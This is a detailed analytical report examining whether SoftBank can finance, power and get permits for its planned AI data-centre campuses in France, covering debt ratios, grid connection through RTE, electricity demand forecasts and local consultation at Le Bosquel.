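On these figures, SoftBank could afford the French equity. Based on the September numbers, it had holdings of about ¥71 trillion and net debt of about ¥11 trillion. If SoftBank borrowed all of the €9 billion or €13.5 billion in the example above, its ratio of net debt to holdings would rise to 18% or 19%.

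But the ratio depends heavily on share prices, especially that of the chip designer Arm, which made up 60% of the value of SoftBank's holdings in June. Arm's share price then dropped from about $355 to $275 in five weeks, and SoftBank's holdings lost 17% of their value. If SoftBank had already borrowed the larger amount for France, a fall of about 25% from the September level would bring the ratio to SoftBank's 25% limit.

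A higher OpenAI valuation could also help SoftBank. SoftBank valued its OpenAI stake at $99.6 billion at the end of September, before it invested another $10 billion. OpenAI's latest funding round would value the company at $1.25 trillion, according to people familiar with it cited by Reuters. At that price, a 13% stake would be worth more than $160 billion.

SoftBank's ratio also leaves out loans secured on shares it holds. The group subtracts these loans from both its debt and its holdings, because the lenders can claim only the shares. That is defensible, but SoftBank still has to pay the interest and can't freely sell the shares. Without this adjustment and a smaller one for hybrid bonds, the June ratio would have been 18.5% instead of 13.0%.

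SoftBank has since increased its Arm-backed loan by $5 billion to about $25 billion, according to 凤凰网's *软银第二季度净亏损约70亿美元，数据中心预付款与融资成本双重承压* (2026), a Chinese account of a Reuters report. It also raised $7.35 billion through contracts that cover all its Intel shares.

On 6 August S&P rated SoftBank BB+, one step below investment grade, while the Japanese agency JCR rated it A. S&P had raised its outlook from negative to stable in July, but JCR's outlook was negative. Agencies use different scales, and Japanese ones tend to rate Japanese companies higher, which helps explain the gap. The S&P rating probably matters more for the French plan, because SoftBank would be looking for lenders and partners outside Japan.

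### Losses and interest

SoftBank made a net loss of ¥1.1 trillion, about $7 billion, between July and September, according to Gulf Times' *Tech investor SoftBank Group logs $7bn quarterly net loss* (2026). A year earlier it had made a profit of ¥2.5 trillion, largely because the value of its OpenAI shares rose. These results swing so much with valuations that they are a poor guide to whether SoftBank can pay its bills.

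SoftBank's financing costs more than doubled to ¥462 billion (about $2.9 billion) in the quarter, which is more than a year of French equity at the hypothetical 20% share. Part of the increase was a one-off charge for repaying a bridge loan early, but SoftBank has also borrowed much more. It raised $56.5 billion in those three months, a record for the group, including an $11.87 billion term loan and $10 billion in dollar bonds.

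SoftBank could still raise very large sums in the autumn of 2026. Reuters pointed out that it is relying on its holdings to gain more in value than it pays in interest. A French data centre without tenants would add to that interest without earning anything.

SoftBank also took a kind of loss that quarter that project finance would not prevent. A subsidiary had paid suppliers $9.5 billion for equipment to generate power for American data centres, and for the factory capacity to make it. When SoftBank's plans changed, it booked a loss of $3.7 billion, mostly on advance payments it could not get back. It may recover up to $2.1 billion through discounts on purchases over the next ten years.

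Goto said competition for power equipment was so fierce that SoftBank had bought it before settling the long-term specifications, and that the group was still working by trial and error. 凤凰网 reported that the cancelled orders included some for the Ohio project, but SoftBank said in its results presentation that the loss was unrelated to Ohio. The confusion probably arose because the subsidiary was buying for several sites, including Ohio.

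SoftBank would need fewer generators in France, where it plans to use the public grid. It could still make the same mistake by buying transformers and cooling equipment or paying grid deposits before it had tenants, in a rush to meet the 2031 date. At late May's exchange rate, the American loss would equal more than a third of the €9 billion in the 20% example.

### OpenAI, Stargate and Ohio

When SoftBank announced the French plan, it still had to pay $20 billion of the $30 billion it had promised OpenAI in February. It has now paid the full amount, in instalments of $10 billion on 1 April, 1 July and 1 October. SoftBank has invested a total of $64.6 billion in OpenAI, for about 13% of the company. It therefore no longer has to fund those instalments alongside the French plan, although it is still paying interest on much of the money it borrowed for them.

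SoftBank had arranged a bridge loan of up to $40 billion to fund the instalments until it could find longer-term money. It drew $30 billion, repaid that by 15 September and cancelled the rest. More than 30 financial institutions took part in the loan. Some might well lend to a French project company, though they would assess the tenant first.

Some lenders had been more hesitant in the spring, when SoftBank wanted to borrow $10 billion against its OpenAI shares. Berthelot reported in May that the company and its bankers had mentioned a target as low as $6 billion, which was the best evidence at the time that SoftBank was running out of room to borrow. But 日本時事新聞 reports that SoftBank signed a $10 billion financing agreement using OpenAI shares in August and drew the money the same month. It may have had to offer better terms than it first wanted to get the full amount.

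Stargate and the Ohio project, neither of which is finished, could each cost up to $500 billion, much more than the French plan. SoftBank shares Stargate with OpenAI, the software company Oracle and MGX. If equity covered 20% of the cost, the owners would have to put $100 billion into the Ohio project alone, about ten times as much as into the first phase in France. That would fall to about $35 billion if tenants bought the chips and construction cost the same per gigawatt as in France.

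SoftBank can't pay for everything at once. From its September position, it could borrow and invest roughly $55 billion before it reached 25%, assuming the new investments held their value. The cheaper version of the Ohio project and the first phase in France would together use more than $45 billion of that, before SoftBank put anything into its other plans in Texas or Abu Dhabi. This is a crude test, because SoftBank would spread the spending over several years and could sell assets, but it suggests that SoftBank can afford the French project mainly if the Ohio one stays within budget.

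SoftBank is also seeking equity from outside investors. Nvidia has promised to invest $3 billion in SB Energy, which plans to list on the stock market. On 30 September SoftBank completed its $3.1 billion purchase of DigitalBridge, an American asset manager that invests in data centres and phone towers. DigitalBridge could help fund the French data centres because asset managers raise money from pension funds and insurers, which like long leases. SoftBank has not announced that SB Energy or DigitalBridge will invest in France.

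### What SoftBank has built so far

SoftBank paid OpenAI in full and on time, but a contract required it to. It has much less of a record of completing the data centres it announces.

ActuIA's 15% figure for Stargate's first year is a weak basis for predictions about France, because ActuIA did not make clear what counted as an actual project. Stargate also has several partners that build sites, so SoftBank's own spending would not measure the whole programme.

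In August, Goto said that OpenAI had signed a lease at SB Energy's Stargate site in Texas and that construction of the first building was on schedule. SoftBank expected to start construction in Ohio before the end of the year. SB Energy had raised about $19 billion since 2019 for all its projects, including power plants and batteries. If equity covered 20% of the cost, the first phase in France would need about $42 billion in loans, more than twice what SB Energy had raised.

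Between April and June, SoftBank paid $6 billion for data-centre and power-generation assets for its American plans. By August it had one large campus under construction and another nearing a lease, against headline plans of $1 trillion. Both programmes were too new to have been completed by then, so it would be fairer to call SoftBank unproven at this scale than to say it has broken its earlier pledges.

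Three years before the Paris announcement, failed bets on start-ups had damaged Son's reputation and SoftBank's share price had halved, according to a Wall Street Journal article in The Currency. Son told his investors he had cried. His recovery since then owes a lot to Arm and OpenAI, two holdings that now also support much of SoftBank's borrowing.

### The fear of a bubble

Investors have become more nervous since the summit. By 10 November SoftBank's shares had lost almost half their value since early June, even after a 14% rise that day. Reuters, as summarised by 凤凰网, attributed the fall to cooling enthusiasm for AI companies in general and fears of tighter regulation after the Democrats won the American midterm elections. The lower share price would make selling new shares a costly way to fund the French data centres, though it does not stop SoftBank from borrowing.

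A Nikkei reporter asked Goto in August whether SoftBank would change course, given the criticism that American technology companies were spending too much on data centres. Goto acknowledged the talk of a bubble but said that supply was far short of demand and that AI technology would slow down without more computing power. He described June's loan-to-value ratio of 13% as "even too safe" and said SoftBank perhaps ought to invest more.

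Goto has an obvious interest in saying so, but OpenAI's lease in Ohio is real evidence of demand, though it doesn't prove there will be demand in France. SoftBank plans to finish the first phase around 2031, and lenders would depend on the rent well into the 2040s, so a shortage in 2026 gives them only modest reassurance. A long lease would move most of the risk of weaker demand to the tenant, which is another reason hyperscalers might hesitate to sign one.

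Goto also argued that France already has electricity to spare. In the United States or Japan, he said, a developer has to build power plants too, which doubles the capital cost. The saving is real, but he seems to have overstated it. Berthelot put the gas-fired power for Ohio at roughly $33 billion, or 7% of that project's headline cost. Even if the Ohio buildings cost only as much per gigawatt as the French ones, the power plants would add about a fifth to the cost.

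## Electricity supply and grid connection

Goto claims that France has electricity to spare, and Macron puts its exports at 90 TWh or more a year. If the first phase ran continuously at its full 3.1 GW, it would use about 27 TWh a year, equal to up to 30% of those exports. The whole 5 GW would use about 44 TWh, which could be nearly half.

French data centres used 4.3 TWh of electricity in 2024, according to SDES's *La consommation d’électricité des data centers en 2024* (2026), official statistics that cover sites using more than 1 GWh a year. That was 31% more than in 2018, but less than a sixth of what the first phase of SoftBank's plan could use in a year.

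### A realistic load

Existing French data centres appear to use only about a third of their capacity on average. Baldassin, Urvoy-Keller and Lopez Pacheco (2026) cite figures from ADEME, the French environment agency, for 350 data centres with 2.6 GW of installed capacity and consumption of 8.26 TWh a year, which gives an average load of 36%. Blum's lower capacity figure of 1.5 GW, combined with the official consumption figure of 4.3 TWh, gives 33%. The two pairs of figures differ by almost a factor of two on the size of the industry.

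AI data centres will probably use much more of their capacity than ordinary ones, which keep some servers idle for busy hours and whose customers may take years to fill the space. A company that has spent tens of billions of euros on chips wants to run them day and night. Average use of 80% of capacity seems realistic for a fully occupied AI campus, though SoftBank has not published its own estimate.

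| Average load | First phase (3.1 GW) | Whole plan (5 GW) | Whole plan as a share of 90 TWh |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 27 TWh | 44 TWh | 49% |
| 80% | 22 TWh | 35 TWh | 39% |
| 60% | 16 TWh | 26 TWh | 29% |
| 36%, as in ADEME's figures | 10 TWh | 16 TWh | 18% |

In the table, SoftBank's gigawatts are taken to include everything the sites draw from the grid, which the company has not confirmed. Its main release, as carried by StorageNewsletter (2026), refers only to "AI data center capacity". Nord France Invest (2026), the regional investment agency, calls the 3 GW "computing power", but the phrase comes from promotional copy and is probably not a technical definition.

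The limits of RTE's fast-track procedure are better evidence. The energy regulator, CRE, approved the procedure for sites of between 400 MW and 1 GW (*La Commission de régulation de l'énergie approuve la procédure de raccordement*, 2025). SoftBank's figures for Bouchain (400 MW) and Le Bosquel (1 GW) match those limits exactly, which would be an odd coincidence if they excluded the power for cooling. Le Bosquel also received 1,000 MW on the fast track, the same as its stated capacity. SoftBank's figures therefore most likely refer to grid connection capacity, at least at those two sites.

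If the capacity figures refer to computing load instead, the first phase would need a 3.9 GW grid connection and the whole plan 6.25 GW, assuming the Ohio project's ratio of generation to computing. At an 80% load, they would use 27 and 44 TWh a year, the same as in the first row of the table, so these are reasonable upper estimates under either interpretation.

### Why exports don't settle the matter

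The 90 TWh of electricity that France exports is a total for the year, but power stations have to generate electricity when people use it. A country that exported 20 GW for half the year and nothing for the other half would still export about 88 TWh. France has the least to spare on cold winter evenings, when electric heating raises demand and solar panels produce nothing, and a data centre would draw about as much power then as on a mild Sunday in May.

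The Shift Project, a French think tank that works to reduce the economy's dependence on fossil fuels, calls relying on the current electricity surplus "un pari très risqué" (a very risky bet). In *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), it argues that an annual surplus does not guarantee enough electricity at every moment or connection capacity in every area.

Electricity supply and grid connection are separate problems, handled by different companies. EDF and its competitors generate and sell electricity, while RTE runs the high-voltage lines and must offer all users access on equal terms. France could have surplus nuclear power on a summer night and still be unable to deliver a gigawatt to Le Bosquel, because no line or substation there could carry it. Even if RTE finished every connection on time, the country could still run short of power on a January evening.

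SoftBank could help with the winter problem by using less power for a few hours. If the first phase shut down completely for the 50 hours of the year when supply is tightest, it would give up about 0.16 TWh, or 0.6% of its maximum annual consumption. A full shutdown is unlikely because operators can pause model training more easily than they can stop answering users, but a partial cut would still help. The tenants would have to agree to leave very expensive chips idle.

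French rules do not require data centres to be flexible in this way. They can volunteer for schemes that pay users to reduce demand, but few do, according to *Securing Network Access*, a guide for investors by the law firm Slaughter and May. SoftBank has not announced any such arrangement.

### How RTE connects a large site

Under the ordinary procedure, a developer first asks RTE for a feasibility study, which takes up to six weeks. RTE then has three months to send a technical and financial proposal. When the developer accepts it, the project joins a first-come, first-served queue. The developer and RTE later sign a full connection agreement, and RTE builds the line and any substation equipment. Slaughter and May advise developers to allow seven to ten years.

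Most of that time goes to getting permits for lines and substations and building them. A developer can apply before it has a building permit, but the project must already be quite well defined, because it could lose its place in the queue if it changes materially.

If connection requests in an area exceed the network's capacity and at least one project would have to wait more than five years, RTE can start a procedure in which the prefect, who represents the state, ranks the projects for connection, according to the Commission nationale du débat public's *Schéma de principe de la démarche de priorisation des raccordements* (2025). Data centres then compete with factories, transport and hospitals for priority. RTE can also offer some users a flexible connection, which relies on other users not all drawing their full power at once. There is no sign that a prefect has ranked projects at any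 of SoftBank's three sites.

Developers on the fast track pay a special contribution towards the cost of network congestion in return for the shorter wait. The procedure covers only sites that the state has identified in advance and that will connect directly to the 400-kilovolt network, the highest voltage in France. According to the regulator's decision (CRE, 2025), RTE reserves capacity for the site rather than the developer. This would explain how Le Bosquel could still appeal to SoftBank after Fluidstack left.

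The port of Dunkirk's tender includes an example of a fast-track contract, RTE's *Engagement de raccordement* (2026). It covers the port's other data-centre site, at Bourbourg, not Loon-Plage. RTE reserved 700 MW at Bourbourg for nine months from 15 December 2025, so the reservation was due to lapse in mid-September 2026 unless RTE extended it or a developer took it up.

Every bidder must sign the contract and provide a €9.2 million bank guarantee, but the contract takes effect only for the bidder the port selects. The winner has seven days to notify RTE. It must also state how much power it wants, when it expects to get its building permit and take its final investment decision, and how quickly its consumption will rise. It then has 30 days to negotiate changes with RTE and 14 days to accept them. The contract ends automatically if the developer loses its rights to the land.

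The guarantee is 10% of the cost of the new line and equipment, so that cost is about €92 million for 700 MW. At the same rate, connecting 3.1 GW would cost about €400 million, less than 1% of SoftBank's €45 billion first-phase budget. This is a rough estimate, because costs vary with distance and developers pay a separate charge to reserve capacity. A developer with that budget would worry much more about how long the connection takes than about what it costs.

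Developers pay for their own connection, but all French electricity users share the cost of strengthening the network further upstream. SoftBank's plan would therefore receive a modest public contribution through the grid, on the same terms as any other large user.

### What is known about the three connections

SoftBank does not appear to have announced a signed connection agreement with RTE for any of its sites. ActuIA pointed out soon after the announcement that official statements did not explain how France would connect 3.1 GW, let alone 5 GW. In SoftBank's release, Economy Minister Lescure praised France's "fast access to the most reliable electrical grid in Europe" but gave no dates.

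| Site | Planned capacity | Known grid capacity | Connection date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Le Bosquel | 1 GW | 1,000 MW on the fast track | none from SoftBank or RTE; a directory lists 240 MW within two years |
| Bouchain | 400 MW | no reservation announced | none announced |
| Loon-Plage | about 1.7 GW, by subtraction | no reservation announced | none announced |

Le Bosquel is the furthest ahead, because its fast-track capacity covers the whole campus that SoftBank plans.

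Bouchain has the high-voltage lines that serve EDF's gas plant, though it was not one of the first five fast-track sites. In a later call for another of its sites, EDF advertised land with "strong potential for electrical connection", which it said would shorten projects considerably. The lines at Bouchain carry power away from the plant, however, so RTE would have to check that they could also bring in 400 MW, especially when the gas plant was not running.

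Loon-Plage is the hardest case because its 1.7 GW is well above the fast track's upper limit. SoftBank might split the site into two connections, or RTE might make a special arrangement. RTE was already strengthening the network nearby. RTE (2025) reported in the February 2025 summary of its long-term grid plan that earthworks had begun on a four-year rebuild of the 400-kilovolt network in Dunkirk's industrial zone. This suggests completion around 2029, which fits the regional development agency's description of land at Loon-Plage with significant power after 2028. But RTE started the work more than a year before SoftBank arrived, to serve the whole zone, so SoftBank will have to share the new capacity with factories.

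SoftBank reportedly obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW project in November, but this may be unrelated to RTE, the grid operator. The project exceeds the limit for the grid procedure, so the status more likely refers to faster planning permits.

If SoftBank signed a grid agreement in early 2027 and RTE needed the fast track's usual three to four years, the power would arrive between early 2030 and early 2031. That fits SoftBank's own date but leaves little or no room in Macron's timetable, which has SoftBank finishing the sites by mid-2030. RTE may be able to go faster where it has already done the studies. A week after the summit, officials and investors were warning that grid constraints and permits could delay the French projects (Chang, 2026, *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges*).

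SoftBank could also lose some of its grid capacity if tenants arrive late. Since 2025, RTE has been able to reduce a user's reserved capacity if the user draws much less power than it requested. A new site can take its full capacity at once, with a review after five years, or build up over at least ten years, with at least three reviews. The law firm Slaughter and May warns that users who sign now should not expect compensation for lost capacity. If SoftBank connected 3.1 GW and used only half of it, RTE could eventually give the rest to another user.

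### Who would sell the power

SoftBank and EDF have not announced an electricity contract or price for any of the sites. EDF announced that it had chosen SoftBank as preferred bidder for the land at Bouchain. Tom's Hardware's *SoftBank to spend up to $87 billion on French AI data centers* lists EDF as a partner in the plan, which could give the impression that the two companies had agreed on supply.

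The nearest comparison is EDF's contract with Data4, a data-centre developer owned by Brookfield. From 2026, Data4 gets the output of 40 MW of EDF's nuclear fleet, about 230 GWh a year, and shares some of the costs and risks, according to Power Technology. Data4 was the first data-centre operator in France to sign such a contract with EDF.

At an 80% load, SoftBank's first phase would need about 94 times the 230 GWh a year that Data4 gets from 40 MW of nuclear capacity. Those 230 GWh are only 66% of what 40 MW would produce running constantly, because reactors close for maintenance and refuelling. On the same terms, SoftBank would need about 3.8 GW of nuclear capacity to cover the first phase's annual consumption, and would still have to buy power elsewhere at times.

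At a hypothetical €60 per megawatt-hour, electricity for the first phase would cost about €1.3 billion a year, and each €10 increase in the price would add more than €200 million a year. The tenants would probably pay this bill.

Network charges typically make up 30–40% of a French data centre's electricity bill. Very large users with steady consumption can get up to 80% off these charges if they meet certain conditions. The maximum discount would cut the electricity bill at SoftBank's sites by roughly a quarter to a third. The discount is presumably among the favourable tariffs that Ruffin objects to, and it is worth far more than the €10 million fund at Le Bosquel.

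### The Shift Project's forecast

The Shift Project published its note on 26 November 2026, updating a report from the previous year. The note takes the capacity for which data centres have access rights to RTE's network, estimates how much electricity they would use by 2050 if developers built a large share of it, and compares that demand with France's expected production and other users' needs. The Shift Project did not release its model's spreadsheet with the note, so outsiders could not yet check how each assumption affected the result.

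Reserved capacity rose from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to 14 GW in November 2025 and nearly 21 GW in October 2026, according to Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026). French companies back only 9% of it, or about 1.9 GW. Breizh-Info is a regional news site reporting The Shift Project's findings second-hand. Its figure of up to 117 TWh in 2050 is close to the rounded 120 TWh on the think tank's own page, which suggests that it copied the numbers correctly.

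On the high trend, data centres would use 80 TWh of electricity in 2035. That is twice what all French transport would use that year once electrified, and four times the country's hydrogen production from electrolysis. By 2050, they would use 120 TWh, more than all of industry.

The forecast of 80 TWh for 2035 is high, but it does not assume that developers will build all 21 GW of reserved capacity. At an 80% load, that capacity would use 147 TWh a year, so the forecast is equivalent to a little over half of it. At the same load, SoftBank's full 5 GW would account for 35 TWh of the forecast.

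A year earlier, the competition authority (Autorité de la concurrence, 2025) had put data-centre consumption much lower, at 12–20 TWh in 2030 and 19–28 TWh in 2035. SoftBank's planned data centres alone would use more than 28 TWh a year if the company finished them by 2035 and ran them at 80% of capacity. The 28 and 80 TWh estimates differ so much mainly because nobody knows how many of the announced projects developers will build.

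The Shift Project sees a limited risk of conflict between electricity uses up to 2035, unless France builds renewable power more slowly than planned. France's electricity surplus could still disappear by then, because the country also wants to move its cars, heating and factories from fossil fuels to electricity. The Shift Project expects a shortfall by 2050 on current trends, unless France successfully carries out a very large programme of new nuclear or renewable power.

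Pauline Denis, the note's lead author, adds that exported electricity is not wasted, because it earns money and cuts emissions elsewhere in Europe when it replaces power from coal or gas. This is a fair objection to treating the surplus as free, but it leaves out the emissions the same data centres would cause if SoftBank built them in a country that relied on gas, which the company plans to use in Ohio.

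### Reserved power and unbuilt projects

RTE, EDF and the government do not appear to have answered the November note directly. RTE had been more optimistic a year earlier. In its December 2025 outlook, it described low-carbon electricity as abundant and ruled out conflicts between uses, as quoted in *Plug baby plug* (2026), a digital-sector report by the Groupe de travail numérique sur l'électrification des usages that argues for connecting data centres faster. In its grid plan, RTE had also said that France could supply new industries with low-carbon power, and that its capacity to do so would grow as it built more nuclear and renewable plants.

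RTE's outlook to 2035 does not differ much from The Shift Project's. But RTE published it before the reservations reached 21 GW and before SoftBank announced its plan, so it is now less reassuring.

The best argument against the higher forecasts is that companies reserve much more capacity than they use. In a chapter of its grid plan on connecting industry, RTE (2025) reported that fewer than 15% of the projects with a right of access had signed the agreement under which RTE carries out the works. It had connected only eight data centres since 2016. RTE warned of "contractual" saturation, in which the network looks full because capacity is reserved for projects that are late or will never happen. In the French AI ministry's figures from January 2026, only 5.8 GW had both a site and a commitment to connect, while data centres had reserved about 14 GW.

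Unbuilt data centres use no electricity, so phantom projects are a good reason to doubt that consumption will reach 80 TWh in 2035. They are a poor answer to the complaint about competition with industry, which LeMagIT's *Datacenters IA en France* (2026) summarises as data centres reserving power at the expense of factories that want to replace fossil fuels. A steelworks that needs a connection for an electric furnace has to wait whether or not the data centre ahead of it ever gets built. The Paris region's planning agency blames both phantom projects and a lack of capacity for waits of up to nine years, according to Loupia's *Pourquoi faut-il jusqu’à neuf ans pour raccorder un data center en Île-de-France* (2026).

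RTE's new authority to take back unused capacity should help, but the review takes place five years after connection, so it doesn't cover projects that never connect. For those projects, RTE relies on deadlines, deposits and guarantees like the ones in the Dunkirk contract.

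## Permits, local consultation and progress to December 2026

SoftBank's clearest step forward after the June summit was at Le Bosquel. On 17 August 2026, a company called Silver Bands France Computcenter Bosquel and the grid operator RTE asked the Commission nationale du débat public (CNDP), the independent body that oversees public consultation on large French projects, to appoint a guarantor for "Le Bosquel AI Factory". A guarantor is a neutral person who checks that developers inform residents properly and answer their questions. CNDP appointed two, Jean-Michel Stievenard and Jean Raymond Wattiez, on 2 September, according to its *Décision n° 2026 / 77 / LE BOSQUEL AI FACTORY / 1* (2026).

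CNDP's decision does not name SoftBank or Sesterce, but Silver Bands is almost certainly their joint venture, or a company the joint venture owns, because CC2SO selected no one else for the site. SoftBank has also given the Silver Bands name to other subsidiaries, including the one it used to buy the American chip designer Ampere. So by August the partners probably had a French company that could sign a lease, apply for permits and eventually borrow.

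The consultation will cover the high-voltage connection as well as the buildings, which is why RTE signed the request.

### A permit application in spring 2027

Silver Bands cannot apply for its first permit until the consultation is over, including the guarantors' report and the company's reply to it, according to a CNDP presentation of the procedure. Macron said on 1 June that work on the sites would begin within a few months. At Le Bosquel, he can only have meant preparatory work, such as the archaeological excavations for which CC2SO sought a contractor in 2025.

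For industrial projects, the process takes nine months on average from the request to the company's final reply, according to the record of an Assemblée nationale hearing. Preparation takes about three of those months. Nine months from 17 August would be mid-May 2027.

CNDP set no dates for Le Bosquel at its September meeting. Its *Communiqué de décisions* (2026) gives dates for a road in Aveyron, a power station north of Paris and a metro extension, whose timetables CNDP has to approve. Le Bosquel comes under an article of the environment code that leaves more of the initiative to the developer, so the lack of dates doesn't mean that SoftBank was late. It is unclear whether the consultation had opened by early December.

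### The consultation at Fouju

The MGX consortium used the same procedure a year earlier for Campus IA, its project at Fouju, also with RTE as co-developer. CNDP appointed the guarantors on 23 July 2025 (CNDP mission letter, 2025). The voluntary consultation ran for six weeks, from 13 October to 23 November (Campus IA, *Dossier de concertation*, 2025). The guarantors delivered their findings on 22 December (Durand and Gillard, *Rapport de la concertation préalable L121-17 / Campus IA*, 2025), and the developers then had two months to reply.

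The local federation of municipalities, Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, expects the first phase of construction in 2027–2028 (*Calendrier du projet Campus IA*, 2026). Business France described the campus as under construction in June 2026, which was probably premature.

The table moves the Fouju dates forward to match the appointment of the guarantors at Le Bosquel. Apart from that appointment, the dates in the last column are estimates that neither SoftBank nor the CNDP has adopted.

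| Step | Fouju | Le Bosquel at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| CNDP appoints guarantors | 23 July 2025 | 2 September 2026 (actual) |
| Consultation opens | 13 October 2025 | late November 2026 |
| Consultation closes | 23 November 2025 | early January 2027 |
| Guarantors report | 22 December 2025 | early February 2027 |
| Developer's reply due | 22 February 2026 | early April 2027 |
| First-phase construction | 2027–2028 | early 2028 to early 2030 |

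At that pace, SoftBank could still meet Macron's target of finishing between late 2029 and mid-2030. It would be very unlikely to open part of Le Bosquel in 2028, the date La Tribune Dimanche reported. To do that, SoftBank would have to get its permits faster than the Fouju developers did, or put up the first building in less than a year.

The dispute in Fouju continued after the consultation. Guarantors take no position on a project, and the developer must respond to their findings but need not change its plans. In April 2026, after reading the developers' reply, the guarantors were still asking for basic information. Their letter, published in CNDP (2026), requested a full timetable for the first phase, including permit procedures and possible delays. They also asked for a monitoring committee with residents, environmental groups and independent scientists, alongside the steering committee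 chaired by a state official. A month later, residents held meetings and a protest picnic.

Despite the dispute, Mistral became the Fouju campus's first customer on 1 June, reserving up to 200 MW, according to Brie des Rivières et Châteaux. The main construction work had not yet begun.

RTE ran a separate consultation on the Fouju connection from 30 July 2025 to 13 February 2026. It lasted more than six months, compared with six weeks for the public consultation on the campus. If RTE does the same at Le Bosquel, the power line could delay the project for longer than the buildings do.

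### Organised opposition

Lescure, the economy minister, thinks France is not immune to the anger that data centres have provoked in the United States, Samir Rahmoune reported on the technology site Clubic on 3 September. In May, Lescure had praised the state for working "in unison" with local authorities to speed up strategic projects, in a statement that SoftBank published.

Later that month, associations and local groups opposed to data centres were trying to coordinate nationally and had chosen SoftBank's project as a symbolic target, according to La Lettre's *La fronde anti-data centers s'organise en France* (2026). The industry lobby France Datacenter had moved faster. The campaigners seem to include Data for Good, a group of technology workers, and Terre de Liens, which buys farmland to keep it in farming.

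Opposition to data centres in France began before SoftBank arrived, though SoftBank is an obvious target because its plan is the largest. The Senate passed a bill to regulate where companies may build data centres, and the lower house received it on 26 March 2026, days before Macron left for Tokyo (Assemblée nationale, *Proposition de loi visant à encadrer l'implantation des centres de données*, 2026). The bill cannot become law until the lower house has also voted on it.

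Boursorama's *En France, l'arrivée d'énormes centres de données bouscule les territoires* (2026) reported in June that some people welcome giant data centres and others decry them. At Le Bosquel, the elected leaders of CC2SO support SoftBank.

### Farmland, water, noise and generators

SoftBank has not yet had to answer objections in detail, because a developer normally publishes its impact study with its permit application. Until SoftBank publishes its study, the best evidence comes from Fouju and from official opinions on other data centres.

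Farmland is mainly an issue at Le Bosquel, where the journalist Louis reports that the campus would cover 64 hectares of fields. The Bouchain site is a former power station, and the Loon-Plage site is in an industrial port. CC2SO had already set the Le Bosquel land aside for business and once promised it to a logistics company, so it can argue that rejecting SoftBank would not necessarily keep the land in farming. But the prefect refused that company an environmental permit in 2024, so opponents can argue that the fields might have survived.

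The data centres' water use will depend largely on how SoftBank cools the chips, and it does not appear to have published its design. Some data centres cool by evaporating water, and a large one can use a great deal in summer. Others circulate the same water through sealed pipes and blow air over them, which uses far less water but needs more fans and electricity. SoftBank could answer the objection about water use by choosing sealed pipes, but the extra fans would make noise harder to control.

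The Fouju developers plan 680 cooling systems for a campus that would draw about 850 MW. At the same ratio, a 1 GW campus at Le Bosquel would need about 800. For a data centre at Corbeil-Essonnes, south of Paris, the regional environmental authority asked the developer to study all sources of noise together and compare the result with the World Health Organization's thresholds for harm to health (MRAe, 2025). Le Bosquel, a village of 350 people, has good reason to ask for the same study. Noise from the nearby A16 motorway could mask some of the cooling systems' hum during the day, but much less of it at night.

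Backup generators cause noise and pollution. Le Bosquel would need roughly 720 of them at Fouju's ratio. They normally burn diesel and emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs. Lescure called the French grid the most reliable in Europe, and if he is right, the generators would run mainly during tests. That reasonably addresses total emissions, but not what residents would breathe if the power failed and hundreds of generators started at once.

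The MRAe asked the Corbeil-Essonnes developer to model these emissions within a five-kilometre radius and to include those from other nearby data centres and generators. A similar request could cause difficulties for SoftBank at Dunkirk, where the port wants another developer to build 400 to 700 MW in neighbouring communes. At Bouchain, the study would presumably have to include emissions from EDF's gas-fired plant.

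The prefect of the Somme, Mouchel-Blaisot, will have to weigh these objections when he decides on the environmental permit, if he is still in the post. In SoftBank Group's May announcement, he called the campus "a major industrial investment with significant economic and social benefits". He said this before SoftBank had submitted an impact study, so opponents can fairly question how open the decision is.

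### The 1.3 GW fast track

On 10 November the Chinese news agency Cailian Press reported, in a single sentence carried by Eastmoney, that SoftBank had obtained fast-track status for a 1.3 GW data-centre project in France. The agency did not name the site or cite a decree. The item appeared at 5.19 p.m. Tokyo time on the day SoftBank published its quarterly results, so the information may have come from the company's presentation.

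Bouchain is too small to be the site. Le Bosquel is possible if SoftBank's 1 GW figure covers only the computers and the 1.3 GW figure includes cooling, or if the company has enlarged its plan. Baxtel lists Le Bosquel as expandable to 1.4 GW, but RTE's fast-track allowance there is 1 GW, so SoftBank would need another 0.3 GW from the grid.

The 1.3 GW figure could also refer to Loon-Plage. If SoftBank's first-phase total counted Le Bosquel at its maximum of 1.4 GW and Bouchain at 400 MW, exactly 1.3 GW would remain for Loon-Plage. But SoftBank announced Le Bosquel as a 1 GW campus in the same week, so the match may be a coincidence.

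Le Bosquel is the more likely candidate, because it is the only one of the three known to have a project company and a consultation procedure. The size of the plan also depends on which site it is. If SoftBank has raised Le Bosquel to 1.3 GW and changed nothing else, the first phase has grown to 3.4 GW. If it has settled on 1.3 GW at Loon-Plage and 1 GW at Le Bosquel, the first phase has shrunk to 2.7 GW, 13% less than it announced. SoftBank does not appear to have changed its official figure of 3.1 GW.

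### What the status speeds up

The fast-track status is most likely that of a project of major national interest (PINM), which the government grants by decree. France created this status in the Green Industry Act of 23 October 2023 for large industrial and infrastructure projects, according to Batiactu's *Vers un changement d'échelle pour les data centers ?* (2026). In May 2025 parliament was still debating whether to open it to data centres, according to Morgan Lewis' *France attracts major data center investment* (2025). By October 2026 a new and contested framework for data centres was in place.

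The status would shorten three procedures, according to w.media's *SoftBank to invest €75 billion in AI Data Center buildouts across France*:

- **Local planning documents.** If a local plan does not allow the project, the state can bring the plan into line with it. Otherwise the local authority would have to revise the plan itself, which can easily take more than a year.
- **Grid connection.** RTE can go through some procedures for the connection more quickly. The status does not by itself create any capacity on the network.
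- **Protected species.** A developer that would harm protected animals or plants needs an exemption, and must show an "imperative reason of major public interest". The government can recognise that reason early, so opponents have less chance of overturning it after the developer has designed the whole project. The developer still has to show that it has no satisfactory alternative and that the species will remain in good condition.

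The 2023 law also lets the state issue the building permit in place of the mayor. This would matter more in a commune that opposed a proposed data centre than in Le Bosquel, where the local authority chose the developer.

SoftBank would still need an environmental authorisation. According to Morgan Lewis, developers now make most of the necessary requests in a single application. These can include an assessment of the effect on protected natural areas and, because the backup generators are so powerful, a licence to operate a power station. An environmental authority then publishes an opinion on the impact study. The developer must answer it in writing by the time the public inquiry or online consultation opens, a requirement restated in Autorité environnementale's *Avis délibéré n° 2025-058 du 12 juin 2025* (2025) on a data centre near Marseille.

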